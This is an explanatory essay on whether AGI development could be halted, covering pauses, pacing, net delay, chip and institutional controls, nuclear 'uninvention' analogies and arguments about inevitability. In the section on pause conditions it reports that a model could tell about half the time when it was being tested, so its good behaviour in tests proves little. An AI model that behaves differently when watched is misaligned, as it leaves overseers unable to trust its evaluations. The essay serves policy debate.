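# Can the development of AGI be stopped, and what would a halt achieve?

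## What stopping AGI development would mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled humans. Companies in the United States, China and elsewhere are trying to build it, and a growing number of researchers, politicians and employees of those companies want the work to slow down or stop. In this debate, a halt is any deliberate stop to the development of more capable AI, with or without an end date. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, list the dangers that a halt would address: loss of human control over the systems, misuse by malicious people, war between states racing for the lead, and an extreme concentration of power. Opponents answer that a halt would deprive the world of large benefits in medicine and science, and that some developer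 would continue anyway.

Definitions of AGI vary in strictness. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) gives a looser one, a level at which automated systems outperform humans on most tasks. A stricter one requires a system to do nearly all intellectual work as well as skilled people. Two forecasters who agree about every fact can therefore name dates years apart because they use different definitions. By the stricter definition, AGI does not exist in December 2026. Such a system could build its successors on its own, and Qatar Day's *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training to Strengthen Safety Measures* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has said current systems cannot yet do this.

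Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. It may follow soon after AGI, because an AGI could do the intellectual work of designing AI. In 1965, I. J. Good argued that a machine able to improve on its own design would build a better machine, which would build a better one still, with each generation arriving sooner than the last. This loop is now called recursive self-improvement. The technological singularity, a term Vernor Vinge popularised in a 1993 essay, is the supposed point at which the loop makes change too fast for humans to follow or predict. Many technologists and academics doubt that it will ever come. Progress would accelerate only if each improvement sped up research by more than the increasing difficulty of the remaining problems slowed it down. Otherwise, progress would stay gradual even if machines did all the research.

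Timing matters so much because such a loop is possible. If superintelligence came ten years after AGI, governments could observe AGI, debate it, and still halt development in time. If it came only a few months after, governments would have to start negotiating a treaty that takes two years before AGI existed. So people who take the singularity seriously want an early decision, even on weak evidence, while people who doubt it see less harm in waiting.

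### The inputs to AI progress

An AI model is, in practice, a very large file of numbers called weights. Training sets these weights. A program feeds the model examples, checks its output, adjusts the weights slightly, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Amodei said in 2024 that the first stage, pre-training, can take months and tens of thousands of specialised chips, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline*. Post-training follows. In one common form, people score the model's answers and the model learns to give answers that score well. Inference means running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task, and it normally leaves the weights unchanged. A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of ability reached so far.

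Training an AI model and running it (inference) both use computing work, or compute, which engineers count in operations (FLOP). Largely the same kinds of chip can do both, so a company that owns a data centre chooses how much of it to use for training the next model and how much for serving customers with the current one.

The same amount of compute can produce more capable models over time, because methods improve. This algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed to reach a given capability. If a new technique halves the operations that a result requires, the same chips can do twice as much. 80,000 Hours (2026), a nonprofit that gives career advice and covers AI risk, cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, which in early 2025 released a model that rivalled the best American ones, reportedly with a fraction of their compute. New methods can also change the pace of the whole field. Epoch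 AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of ability, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer.

Data is another input. It includes text and images, human ratings of answers, and increasingly practice environments in which a model attempts tasks and receives a score. Developers also need skilled people to decide what to try and work out why it failed. The money available for all these inputs has been growing quickly. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, put the growth in frontier companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, at 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and an annualised 8 times in the part of 2026 his data covered. Companies use revenue to buy compute for building better models, which then bring in more revenue.

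AI systems have recently become an input to AI development. The closest look at this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, sent four researchers into Anthropic for 11 weeks, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The researchers estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), The Indian Express reported. They were confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up and attributed most of it to AI.

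Staff who used Anthropic's strongest internal model told the same researchers that it made them about 12 times as productive, far above the figure of 1.9. The gap may exist partly because people overrate the help they get, and partly because the model was too new for its effect to show up in the scores. But AI research also depends on experiments that need chips and time, and a researcher who writes code 12 times faster still has to wait for them. METR also concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, according to a summary by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

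### How near AGI may be in late 2026

Some forecasters sharply shortened their timelines in November 2026, largely because of the METR findings. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. By this they mean roughly a system working alone that a company would prefer to the world's best human researchers working without AI. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent and warns against treating full superintelligence that year as the baseline. By Mother Jones' reading, even most people who fear an AI catastrophe expect the extreme risks in a few years, not a few months. Naam, in *The Most Important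 Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks the trend lines behind the short forecasts are misleading because benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a program can mark right or wrong. In data on internal use at OpenAI and Google, AI handles much shorter pieces of real work than those trend lines imply, and he finds the gap widening. His critique uses little if any data from Anthropic, the one company that METR examined, so he and METR could each be right about the companies they studied. Zvi advises making plans that would work if the crucial events come in 2027 and would still hold up if they come later, which seems sound whoever is correct.

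### What people mean by stopping

People mean quite different things by "stopping" AI development, but it need not affect the AI they already use. As 80,000 Hours points out, companies could stop building more powerful systems while the public went on using ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini as before.

Some want a permanent prohibition. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI for good, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports. A pause has an end in view. The end can be a date, as in *A Narrow Path* (2024), a plan by Miotti and colleagues that, in the description of Barnett and colleagues, would prevent superintelligence for two decades. Or the pause can last until somebody satisfies a condition. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who sits on OpenAI's board, has called for a pause until alignment and security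 are in a much better place, according to Zvi. (Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend.)

A pause that ends on a set date is easy to check, but the date may arrive before the problem is solved. A pause that ends when a condition is met can last as long as the problem requires, but somebody has to be able to tell whether the condition holds. 80,000 Hours reports that OpenAI's model Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, so good behaviour in such tests proves little. If nobody can verify the condition, the pause will probably become a permanent ban if the judges are strict, or a formality if they are lenient.

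Pacing means slowing development without stopping it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued for improving AI more slowly so that risk prevention has time to keep up. Common Dreams quotes him as calling a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable". One way to pace is for regulators to cap the compute that goes into a single model and raise the cap slowly. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggest letting companies use a model for AI research only some months, perhaps nine, after it finishes training. Pacing and pausing overlap in practice, though, since their simplest option for pacing is a temporary pause on all improvement of frontier models.

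How long a halt lasts is separate from how much it covers. The bill from Casar and Sanders would permanently ban superintelligence, but today's chatbots and programs that predict the shapes of proteins would stay legal. Such a ban would require lawmakers to define the forbidden system before anyone has built one, and to say how a developer would know it was getting close to building it.

A halt can also apply to different stages of the work, and its effect depends heavily on which one. A ban on release keeps a finished model from the public but lets the developer go on using it. The Indian Express notes that the models behind the speed-up at Anthropic were unreleased. A ban on release alone would therefore not have prevented it.

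A stop to training prevents new models, or at least new large ones. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* describes Anthropic's decision to delay pre-training its next model from November to January. This held back one stage of one company's training. Finished models keep running during such a stop, and some of their work is AI research. That is why Barnett and colleagues treat limits on training, post-training and inference as separate capacities that a government may need. If dangerous models already exist, limits on training come too late, and a government would have to limit inference.

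If a ban covers training but not research, people and AI systems can spend it finding better techniques to use when it ends. Banning research too would address this, but it means deciding which lines of inquiry count, which is harder than counting chips. For a short pause, Lifland and colleagues would avoid some of these problems by requiring companies to spend all their compute on inference for outside customers. Existing products would stay available, and no compute would be left for training or large in-house experiments. People could still think about algorithms, and outside customers could still use the models to help them do so.

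### Net delay

Net delay, meaning how much later a given capability arrives because of a halt, measures what the halt gains much better than its length does.

Suppose AGI would arrive at the start of 2030 without intervention, but governments pause training for two years from the start of 2028. During the pause, factories keep making chips and researchers keep improving their methods. When training resumes in 2030, developers have more hardware and better techniques than they had in 2028, so the remaining work takes one year instead of two. The two-year pause therefore delays AGI by one year, to 2031. If hardware and methods had stayed as they were in 2028, it would have delayed AGI by two years, to 2032.

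Estimating net delay requires a forecast of what would have happened without the halt, because nobody can observe that. A pause that begins in 2029 would not delay AGI if AGI arrives in 2028. People who disagree about how near AGI is will therefore also disagree about how much the same halt would delay it.

The figure also depends on which capability is being delayed. Amodei has proposed that companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor, as Common Dreams reports. If, for illustration, one or two generations of models remain before AGI and ten more lie between AGI and superintelligence, the rule would delay AGI by a few months. Ten waits of 90 days would then add about two and a half years between AGI and superintelligence, provided that developers could do no useful work on the successor while waiting. The voluntary 14-day wait that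 Anthropic has adopted, which Qatar Day reports, would add under five months. A rule that barely changes the date of AGI could therefore still give people much longer to react to it.

People disagree about what a halt should act on. Some would restrain the technology itself, meaning its chips, methods and knowledge. Others would restrain the companies, investors and states that drive it, and a third group thinks neither approach can work for long. The dispute is also about how much net delay a halt could produce and what anyone could do with the time.

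## Two targets for a halt: the technology or the institutions behind it

A halt can act on knowledge, artefacts, organisations and incentives. Knowledge means published papers and the skills of the people who train models. Artefacts are chips, the data centres that hold them, and model weights. Organisations are AI companies and the ministries that fund, license or buy from them. Incentives are their reasons for continuing, mostly profit and rivalry between states. People who want to stop "the technology" usually mean knowledge and artefacts, while people who want to stop "the companies" or "the race" mean organisations and incentives.

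No government could remove published knowledge, because it would have to find and destroy every copy of papers and code stored on computers all over the world. Skill exists only in people, so it fades if they stop practising and train no successors, but that takes decades. Preventing new knowledge is much easier, because a government can ban a line of research or stop funding it.

Chips are physical and expensive, so a state can count, seize or destroy them. To prevent their replacement, it also has to control the factories that make them. A model's weights are harder to remove because they are only a file. A company can delete weights it has kept secret, but once it has published them, strangers hold copies and nobody can get them all back.

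Organisations look like the easiest target because a legislature can close a company with one law, but the staff, equipment and investors' money would remain. Removing the profit motive would take a ban on sales, or taxes and liability heavy enough that investors expect to lose money. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) cites an estimate by The Information that Anthropic alone signed agreements for up to $517 billion of compute in the eleven months to August 2026. Those who have committed such sums would fight a halt. Rivalry between states would end only if each state believed either that the others had stopped too or that it was safer without the technology.

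### The case for acting on institutions

The claim that only political structures can be stopped rests on a short argument:

- People cannot unlearn what they know, so knowledge stays available once it is out.
- Technology has effects only through the organisations that build it, pay for it and run it.
- Laws, courts and investors can make organisations stop.
- So anyone who wants to stop a technology has to act on those organisations.

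The point about organisations is true of frontier AI today, since no hobbyist has enough chips to train a frontier model. Rosenbacke and colleagues build on this by separating technical control from institutional control. Technical control means that somebody can monitor, constrain or stop a system. Institutional control means that identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide to do so. They argue that people hand control to AI one delegation at a time, inside organisations where nobody is in a position to refuse. An off switch is of little use if nobody has the authority to press it, or if everyone who does would lose their job for pressing it.

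The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, focuses on incentives. It argues that talk of imminent AGI makes the present course of AI look inevitable, because if one company does not get there, another supposedly will. Companies use such talk to raise money, and governments use it to excuse not regulating the AI that already affects their citizens. On this view, the belief that AGI is imminent is one of the incentives, and if investors stopped believing it, much of the money for chips would go elsewhere. *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie, 1996) describes the same mechanism in the chip industry. Companies based their investments on Moore's law, the prediction that the number of components on a chip would double regularly, and so helped make it true.

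Critics' chances of talking investors out of this belief depend on whether it is false. The AI Now Institute relied partly on a survey from early 2025, in which 76 per cent of nearly 500 AI researchers thought scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. The survey predates METR's findings at Anthropic and the shorter forecasts of November 2026. If AGI is a few years away, investors have a reason to fund it that no critique of marketing will remove. The institute is still right to ask who gains from talk of AGI.

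*Autonomous Technology* (1977), by the political theorist Langdon Winner, gives a more general account of why organisations are hard to redirect. Winner described "reverse adaptation", in which an organisation adjusts its goals to suit the technical means it already has. A company with a huge data centre, for example, will look for reasons to use it. He also proposed a remedy that resembles a short pause, in which people could deliberately disconnect part of a technical system for a while to learn what they depended on and what they could do without. He meant this as a method of inquiry and did not advocate smashing machines.

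Even if every premise of the argument for acting on institutions is true, it does not follow that institutions are the only possible target, because the premises leave out artefacts such as chips. A laboratory without chips cannot train AI systems, even if its engineers still know how chips work. The premise about unlearning also covers only what people already know. If AGI needs ideas that nobody has had yet, a ban on research could prevent their discovery, and the difficulty of taking knowledge back becomes a reason to act before somebody discovers them.

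### The case for acting on the technology

The opposite claim is that institutions are replaceable. Companies fail, governments lose elections and treaties lapse. If the chips, methods and trained people remain, and somebody can still gain by using them, a new organisation will take up the work. A halt will therefore last only if it takes away the means of building AGI.

Jacques Ellul, a French sociologist, supplied much of the background to this view in *The Technological Society* (1954). He used the word "technique" for all the methods that people adopt in any field because they are the most efficient, including machines, accounting, advertising and public administration. Ellul thought that techniques combine and multiply with little direction from anyone, and that politicians who try to steer them end up relying on technicians. His argument fits the claim imperfectly, though. If a ministry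 is itself a technique, then technology and institutions are not separate targets, and replacing one government with another leaves most techniques in place.

Theodore Kaczynski, the American terrorist known as the Unabomber, drew a violent conclusion from similar premises. He murdered three people and wounded many others in a 17-year bombing campaign. In 1995 The New York Times and The Washington Post published his manifesto under duress, to try to end the killing. In it he called for a revolution to overthrow the economic and technological basis of society rather than governments. He argued that modern technology is a single system whose parts depend on each other, so nobody can keep the good parts and discard the bad ones. Medicine, for instance, needs chemistry, computing and a rich industrial economy. He concluded that any reform that left the system standing would fail.

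The manifesto also contains a distinction that counts against its own choice of target. Kaczynski separated technology that a small community can maintain alone from technology that depends on large-scale organisation, and noted that people lost the second kind after Rome fell. Aqueducts, for example, fell into disrepair because nobody could organise their upkeep. This is close to the political argument's premise that technology has its effects through organisations.

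One of Kaczynski's bombs gravely injured a friend of Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems. In *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), Joy called the killings murderous and criminally insane, but saw some merit in one passage of the manifesto. The passage describes people who let machines make more and more decisions because the results are better, until they depend on the machines so heavily that switching them off would amount to suicide.

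Joy's own argument concerned genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics. He wrote that nuclear weapons had required rare materials and large facilities, whereas these technologies could copy themselves, and a small group with the right knowledge might be able to use them to kill on a vast scale. He thought defences were either impossible to build in time or as dangerous as the threat, and he also rejected escape into space. Because ideas are easy to copy and impossible to take back, he saw one remaining option, which he called relinquishment. It meant limiting development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

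Although Joy's target was knowledge, he proposed to limit it almost entirely through institutions. He wanted treaties, inspections on an unprecedented scale, new protection for trade secrets that inspectors would see, and an oath for scientists that included a duty to blow the whistle. He expected verification to be harder the more closely the forbidden work resembled legitimate work. This is a serious difficulty for AI, since the same chips can train a forbidden model or run a legal one for customers.

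Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose forecasts of intelligent machines had first alarmed Joy, replied the same year in *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000). He agreed with Joy that the dangers were real, and with Kaczynski that the benefits and risks of technology are deeply entangled, but he thought the benefits outweighed the risks. Giving up a whole field, he argued, would deny treatment to people with cancer and would be economic suicide for any company or country. It would also drive the work underground, where the least responsible people would have a monopoly on it. He did accept "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as an agreement among nanotechnologists never to build a device that can copy itself in a natural environment.

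Max More, a philosopher who favours human enhancement, was harsher in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*. He asked how anyone could stop every company, government and hidden group in the world. He thought relinquishment by consent was a utopian fantasy, and that adding coercion would make it a "frightening dystopia".

Joy and Kurzweil disagree mainly about how narrow a prohibition can be and still work. Joy feared technologies that anyone could use with knowledge alone, and Kurzweil feared secret laboratories. Frontier AI in 2026 differs from what either man expected, and the difference helps the case for restraint. A frontier training run needs a large quantity of specialised hardware, and in that respect it is more like the bomb of 1945 than Joy's plague. It is therefore harder to do in secret than work on a laboratory bench. A ban on the largest training runs would also be fairly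 fine-grained, since it would leave most uses of computers alone. Both advantages shrink if algorithmic progress keeps cutting the compute that a dangerous model requires.

### Whether people can lose a technology

Two sociologists at the University of Edinburgh, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), challenged the premise that people cannot unlearn what they know. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, they argued that humanity could, in a qualified sense, uninvent even the atomic bomb. Their argument depends on the difference between explicit and tacit knowledge. People can write down, store and copy explicit knowledge. Tacit knowledge is what they can do but cannot fully put into words, such as riding a bicycle. They pass it on through practice, so it is lost if a generation of practitioners has no successors. Anyone who wanted it back would have to repeat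 much of the original work of invention.

The history of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build the atomic bomb, supports them. In 1942 its scientific leader, J. Robert Oppenheimer, thought that three experienced theorists and about as many younger ones could solve the design's theoretical problems. The first plan for the Los Alamos laboratory called for 18 senior physicists. Less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000. Most of the physics was known by 1943, but to build a bomb the staff still had to learn to cast explosives without cracks or bubbles, mould plutonium, and fire many detonators at almost the same instant.

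Later programmes could draw on what the Americans had done. As reprinted in Knowing Machines, the study gives these dates:

| Programme | Start and first explosion | What the designers had to begin with |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942–1945 | Published physics |
| Soviet Union | 1945–1949 | A diagram and description of the American bomb, but nobody who had worked on it |
| Britain | 1947–1952 | Scientists who had worked on it, but few written records |
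| France | 1955–1960 | Their own design, as far as anyone knows |
| China | About 1955–1964 | Their own design, with some data on implosion that Soviet advisers had shredded |

The spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union the American atomic bomb design, but Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet work on the bomb, said his team still had to repeat all the same calculations and experiments. The British had more than twenty people who had been at Los Alamos, yet they could not stop their explosive castings from shrinking unevenly and filled the gaps with adhesive tape. According to American officials, Pakistan later received a complete Chinese design and needed several years to master it.

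These dates overstate the role of skill, because the Soviet Union and Britain also had to build an industry to produce plutonium, and other British government bodies were slow to release staff to the project. MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviews with nearly fifty current and retired members of American weapons laboratories are better evidence. Designers told them that even computer programs of up to a million lines could not replace judgement formed by working beside experienced colleagues and watching real tests. Confidence in the computer models grew during a voluntary halt to testing that began in 1958, but a later test showed that the models had badly underestimated how ageing affected the weapons. The anthropologist Gusterson (2005) found that during a later period without tests, designers were so unsure of their weapons that replacing a glue could frighten them.

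MacKenzie and Spinardi suggested that a gap of perhaps two generations would be long enough for the skills to vanish, but they doubted that the bomb would then be as hard to build as it was the first time. People would know that it was possible, and they could borrow skills from nuclear power and the civilian use of explosives. There might also be a cruder, quicker route that no state had bothered to try.

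All three limits are tighter for AI. Everyone knows that large language models work. Ordinary software companies and universities would keep most of the relevant skills alive during a ban on frontier training. Algorithmic progress keeps producing cheaper ways to reach the same capability. Two further differences make AI easier to recover than the bomb. A copy of a model's weights runs as well as the original, whereas a bomb design still has to be built. And an AI researcher who has lost a skill can try again the same day on a small model, whereas a bomb designer needs explosives, plutonium and a test site. Current models can also explain methods and write code, so some knowledge that used to be tacit is now stored in their weights. Frontier laboratories surely have tacit skills, such as keeping a run of several months stable across tens of thousands of chips, but losing them seems unlikely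 to delay anyone by more than a year or two.

Nobody has built AGI itself, so its feasibility is still in doubt. Until 1945 the German and Soviet governments doubted that an atomic bomb was feasible enough to justify the expense. The American explosions removed that doubt, and Stalin turned a modest research effort into an all-out programme. Britain's test in 1952 encouraged the French. The first AGI would probably have a similar effect, because every government and investor would then know that money spent on building one would not be wasted. A halt could preserve some of the doubt only if it began before AGI existed.

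### Four thought experiments

Removing each target while leaving the others in place shows how much it contributes. Nobody has run these experiments with AI, so the times are rough estimates.

If every frontier laboratory closed but the chips and papers remained, the companies that own the data centres would have idle machines and thousands of job applicants. Researchers already move between laboratories. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention Jacob Coxon, who worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic before he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Whole teams that moved together could be training again within months if somebody had kept the weights. A new laboratory without established teams would take longer. The United States opened a second nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, in 1952. Its first two tests failed, and it had no successful test until 1955, partly because it chose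 not to copy Los Alamos. If a law closed the laboratories and barred their staff from similar work, the delay might therefore reach two or three years.

If the chips vanished but the laboratories remained, researchers would still have their methods and saved model weights, but nothing to run them on. How soon they resumed would depend on the chip factories. If the world's stock of AI chips had been doubling every year, half of it would be less than a year old, and factories working at the last year's rate could replace all of it in two years. A single laboratory that got the first deliveries might assemble a frontier cluster in months. If the factories vanished too, engineers would have to rebuild some of the most intricate machinery ever made and recover much tacit knowledge, which could take nearly a decade. Meanwhile, laboratories could improve their methods on paper and on whatever ordinary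 computers were left.

The delay is probably shortest if the papers and code vanish but the researchers stay. British scientists wrote a working manual for the bomb from memory, and AI researchers could write down the main methods in weeks. Rebuilding the software might take a few more months. Students, small companies and countries without an experienced team would suffer most, because they learn from publications. Destroying the literature would therefore leave the field to the existing frontier laboratories, which would need it least. If the papers and chips remained but the researchers were gone, the situation would be closer to the Soviet one. Engineers from neighbouring fields would have to learn by trial and error, perhaps for a year or two.

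Finally, one state might ban frontier development while the others continue. If that state is the leader, the world loses its contribution and has to wait for the next developer to catch up. If it is far behind, the date of AGI hardly changes. Some of its researchers and investors may also emigrate. The chips, the papers and the people who stayed would still be there, so a new government could restart the work within weeks of repealing the ban. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe the general difficulty, which is that each company or country can slow its own work but none can slow the others.

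In all four cases, resuming takes roughly as long as rebuilding the slowest missing part, since people can rebuild the others at the same time. For AI, that part is almost certainly the capacity to make chips. Incentives, by contrast, determine whether anyone starts rebuilding at all, and every other loss is temporary while they remain.

Removing an incentive may not stop work already under way, though. Joy notes that the Manhattan Project began from fear of a German bomb and continued after Germany surrendered. He thinks the most likely explanation is momentum, because the first test was so close. The war against Japan gave the United States another reason to continue, so the example is weaker evidence than he implies, but it still suggests that an organisation near its goal will find new reasons to reach it.

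### Why each target needs the other

Controls on chips also depend on political institutions. Some authority has to decide who may buy the chips, inspect the data centres and punish people who cheat, and it has to keep doing so after the next election. The claim that only restraint of the technology lasts is therefore self-defeating, because institutions too changeable to stop AI would also be too changeable to keep controlling chips.

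The political approach also has a weakness. Inspectors cannot see AGI development directly, so to enforce a law against it they need something physical to count. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists what a state needs for a nuclear weapon besides the will to have one: enriched uranium or plutonium, specialists, processing plants, money, test sites, and institutions able to run a large construction project. Most of these leave traces. A law is much harder to enforce when the means of building a technology are small and common, as Joy feared they would become.

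Winner's essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980) argues that some technologies practically require a certain arrangement of power. A country with atomic bombs needs a centralised chain of command to control them tightly, even if it is otherwise democratic. By the same reasoning, AI that only a few enormous data centres can train suits a world of a few enormous companies. Winner might well dislike that concentration, but it gives a government few sites to inspect. If researchers learned to train equally capable models on home computers, inspecting those sites would become useless, and a halt would require the surveillance of ordinary life that More feared.

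People who study nuclear disarmament have largely stopped choosing between the two targets. MacKenzie and Spinardi wanted policy to act on skills, materials and interests together, and thought governments had concentrated on materials because they are concrete. In a newspaper summary, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they called lasting disarmament ultimately a political problem. In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, Ritchie (2023) describes a weapons complex as a network of materials, competencies, meanings and institutions, all of which must be undone to make disarmament hard to reverse.

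The same combination makes sense for AI, because political and material restraints protect against different failures. A halt needs political action to begin and continued political support to last, but that support can disappear in a single election or crisis. If the halt consisted only of a law, training could then restart almost at once. If it had also closed the chip factories and let the existing chips wear out, a government that changed its mind would have to wait years for its first large training run, which would give its rivals time to notice and object.

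## Whether AGI is bound to be built

Every plan for a halt assumes that people can affect whether or when AGI arrives, and many people in the AI industry doubt it. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told The New York Times in 2019 that "technology happens because it is possible", a deliberate echo of Oppenheimer. When people call AGI inevitable, they may mean any of these claims:

- People will build AGI at some time.
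- They will build it soon.
- No choice that anyone could realistically make will change when they build it or what form it takes.

It is easy to slide from saying that AGI will be built eventually to saying that it will be built now. Borretti (2026), in *On Inevitability*, compares this step with the reasoning of someone who sees no reason not to die today because they will die one day. The example also counts against the claim that choices make no difference. Everybody dies, but a healthy thirty-year-old will probably survive this year, and will probably live longer if she doesn't smoke. In the same way, AGI could be certain to arrive within a thousand years and still be a century away, and a law could move the date by decades.

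People can believe that AGI will come soon and still think that choices make a difference. Lifland and colleagues, for example, expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, but only if nobody deliberately slows development by much.

Borretti suggests saying "n-inevitable", where n is a number of years, so that people have to name a date. He concedes that almost anything will happen over the whole future of humanity. That is too generous to his opponents, because even the claim that AGI will come eventually needs an argument. Suppose the chance of AGI were 10 per cent this century and halved each century for as long as AGI had not arrived. The total chance would never reach 19 per cent. An event is certain in the long run only if its chance per century does not shrink too quickly. The chance of AGI might well grow as computers get cheaper, but it could also shrink if a prohibition became an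 established custom.

### The strongest arguments for inevitability

Vinge (1993) opened *The Coming Technological Singularity* by forecasting that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end soon afterwards. He added that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He thought governments could not stop it even if all of them were terrified of it. He argued that each advance in automation gives its owner such an economic or military advantage that a ban would only ensure that someone else made the advance first.

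Vinge therefore traced the singularity to human competitiveness and to what technology makes possible. He believed superhuman intelligence was coming soon, but thought people were free to set initial conditions that would make the outcome less harmful, noting that small things can trigger the largest avalanche. He was also less certain than his reputation suggests. His list of works, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, includes a 2007 talk called "What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?"

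In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a more careful version of the claim that AGI will eventually be built. His technological completion conjecture holds that if scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. The conjecture does not include a date. Because its condition concerns research as a whole, it is still met if governments ban only AGI and other research continues. The conjecture therefore implies that any such ban will eventually fail.

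Bostrom acknowledged that this conjecture could be false. A technology might be physically possible but too hard for anyone ever to develop, or people might be able to develop it and never do so. A permanent ban on AGI would be an example of the second case. Citing the conjecture as proof that no ban can last would therefore be circular, because a lasting ban would refute it. Bostrom later wrote in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that even if people will develop every possible technology, the timing and order can still matter a great deal.

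Neither Vinge nor Bostrom explained in much detail how competition overrides what people want. Allan Dafoe, now director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, tried to do so in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). Technological determinism is the view that people's choices hardly change the course of technology. Dafoe observed that scholars mostly use the term to dismiss one another. Writers such as Ellul and Winner had described technology as partly autonomous. A later generation, the social constructivists, studied particular inventions closely and saw only people, with their interests and ideologies, trying many designs that failed. Early bicycles came in many shapes, and a different one could have won.

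Dafoe thinks the constructivists were right that social choices shaped the bicycle, but wrong to conclude that long-run trends need no explanation. How much choice researchers find depends partly on the scale they study. Those who look at one workshop over five years will find plenty, whereas those who look at whole civilisations over a thousand years will find that they keep gaining more energy, taller buildings and faster transport.

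He also distinguishes weaker and stronger forms of determinism. In an interview with 80,000 Hours in February 2025, he began with a mild version, "technological politics", in which people pursue political aims through design. The straight boulevards of Paris, for example, helped cavalry reach riots. "Technological momentum" is somewhat stronger. For example, once Americans had built spread-out cities around the car, the money already spent made dense, walkable cities hard to build.

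The strongest version is Dafoe's own, which he calls military–economic adaptationism. It works in steps:

1. Several groups compete for territory, customers or other resources.
2. One group adopts a new technology that gives it an advantage.
3. The others either adopt the technology too or lose resources to the group that has it.
4. After enough time, nearly all the surviving groups use it, including those that would have preferred a world without it.

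Dafoe argues that "military economic competition" pushes people to adopt new technologies. He is replying to an old objection to technological determinism, that nobody has to use a technology just because it exists. Competition may spread a technology even when it makes people worse off, as happened with farming. The evidence he cites suggests that the typical person's health worsened after the adoption of agriculture and did not recover until the Industrial Revolution. Farming spread anyway, presumably because farmers could feed more people, and more soldiers, from the same land.

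This mechanism works only when competition is strong enough to punish groups that abstain, the advantage is large enough to be worth copying, and the groups cannot agree to abstain together. It also explains the spread of a technology better than its invention. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad support Dafoe on the spread, arguing that countries adopt technology faster when they fear attack or coercion by others. But they also note that states overwhelmingly use technology invented abroad. AGI has not been invented, so no country has yet lost anything to a rival that has it. A determinist can answer that competition already rewards each step toward AGI, since a better model brings in more customers now. That is a good answer as long as each step earns enough to pay for the next.

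The boldest case that AGI is bound to be built comes from Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*. The three founded Mechanize, a start-up that makes virtual workplaces and training data for automating jobs. (Matthew Barnett of Mechanize is not the Peter Barnett who co-wrote *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*.) They compare humanity to a stream that reaches the valley floor whatever barriers people put in its way.

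Barnett and colleagues base this partly on the "tech tree", a chart of which inventions depend on which others. Asterisk's *The Universal Tech Tree* traces the idea to a 1980 board game, *Civilization*. Nobody could invent the telescope, for example, before people could grind lenses. Barnett and colleagues conclude that people discover the order of inventions rather than choose it. The rest of their case is economic. They argue that people can give up a technology that has a good substitute, but not one that offers a quick and overwhelming advantage. Coal and gas can replace nuclear power, for example. But AI could in principle do any task, so they expect that a country that refused it would fall far behind.

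They apply the same reasoning to the form that AI takes. A vacuum cleaner helps a person clean faster, but someone still has to be in each room. A thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. They conclude that AI that replaces workers will eventually outcompete AI that assists them, whatever developers would prefer to build.

Despite their essay's title, Mechanize's founders accept that choices can affect when AGI arrives. They say that barriers can delay a technology and that people can choose whether to hasten this one, and they finish by inviting software engineers to help. Zvi, in *You Better Mechanize*, describes them as believing AGI is relatively far off. A supporter of a twenty-year pause could accept their whole theory of history and disagree only about whether delay is desirable. The founders think it is not, mainly because full automation could bring medical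 cures and enormous wealth sooner.

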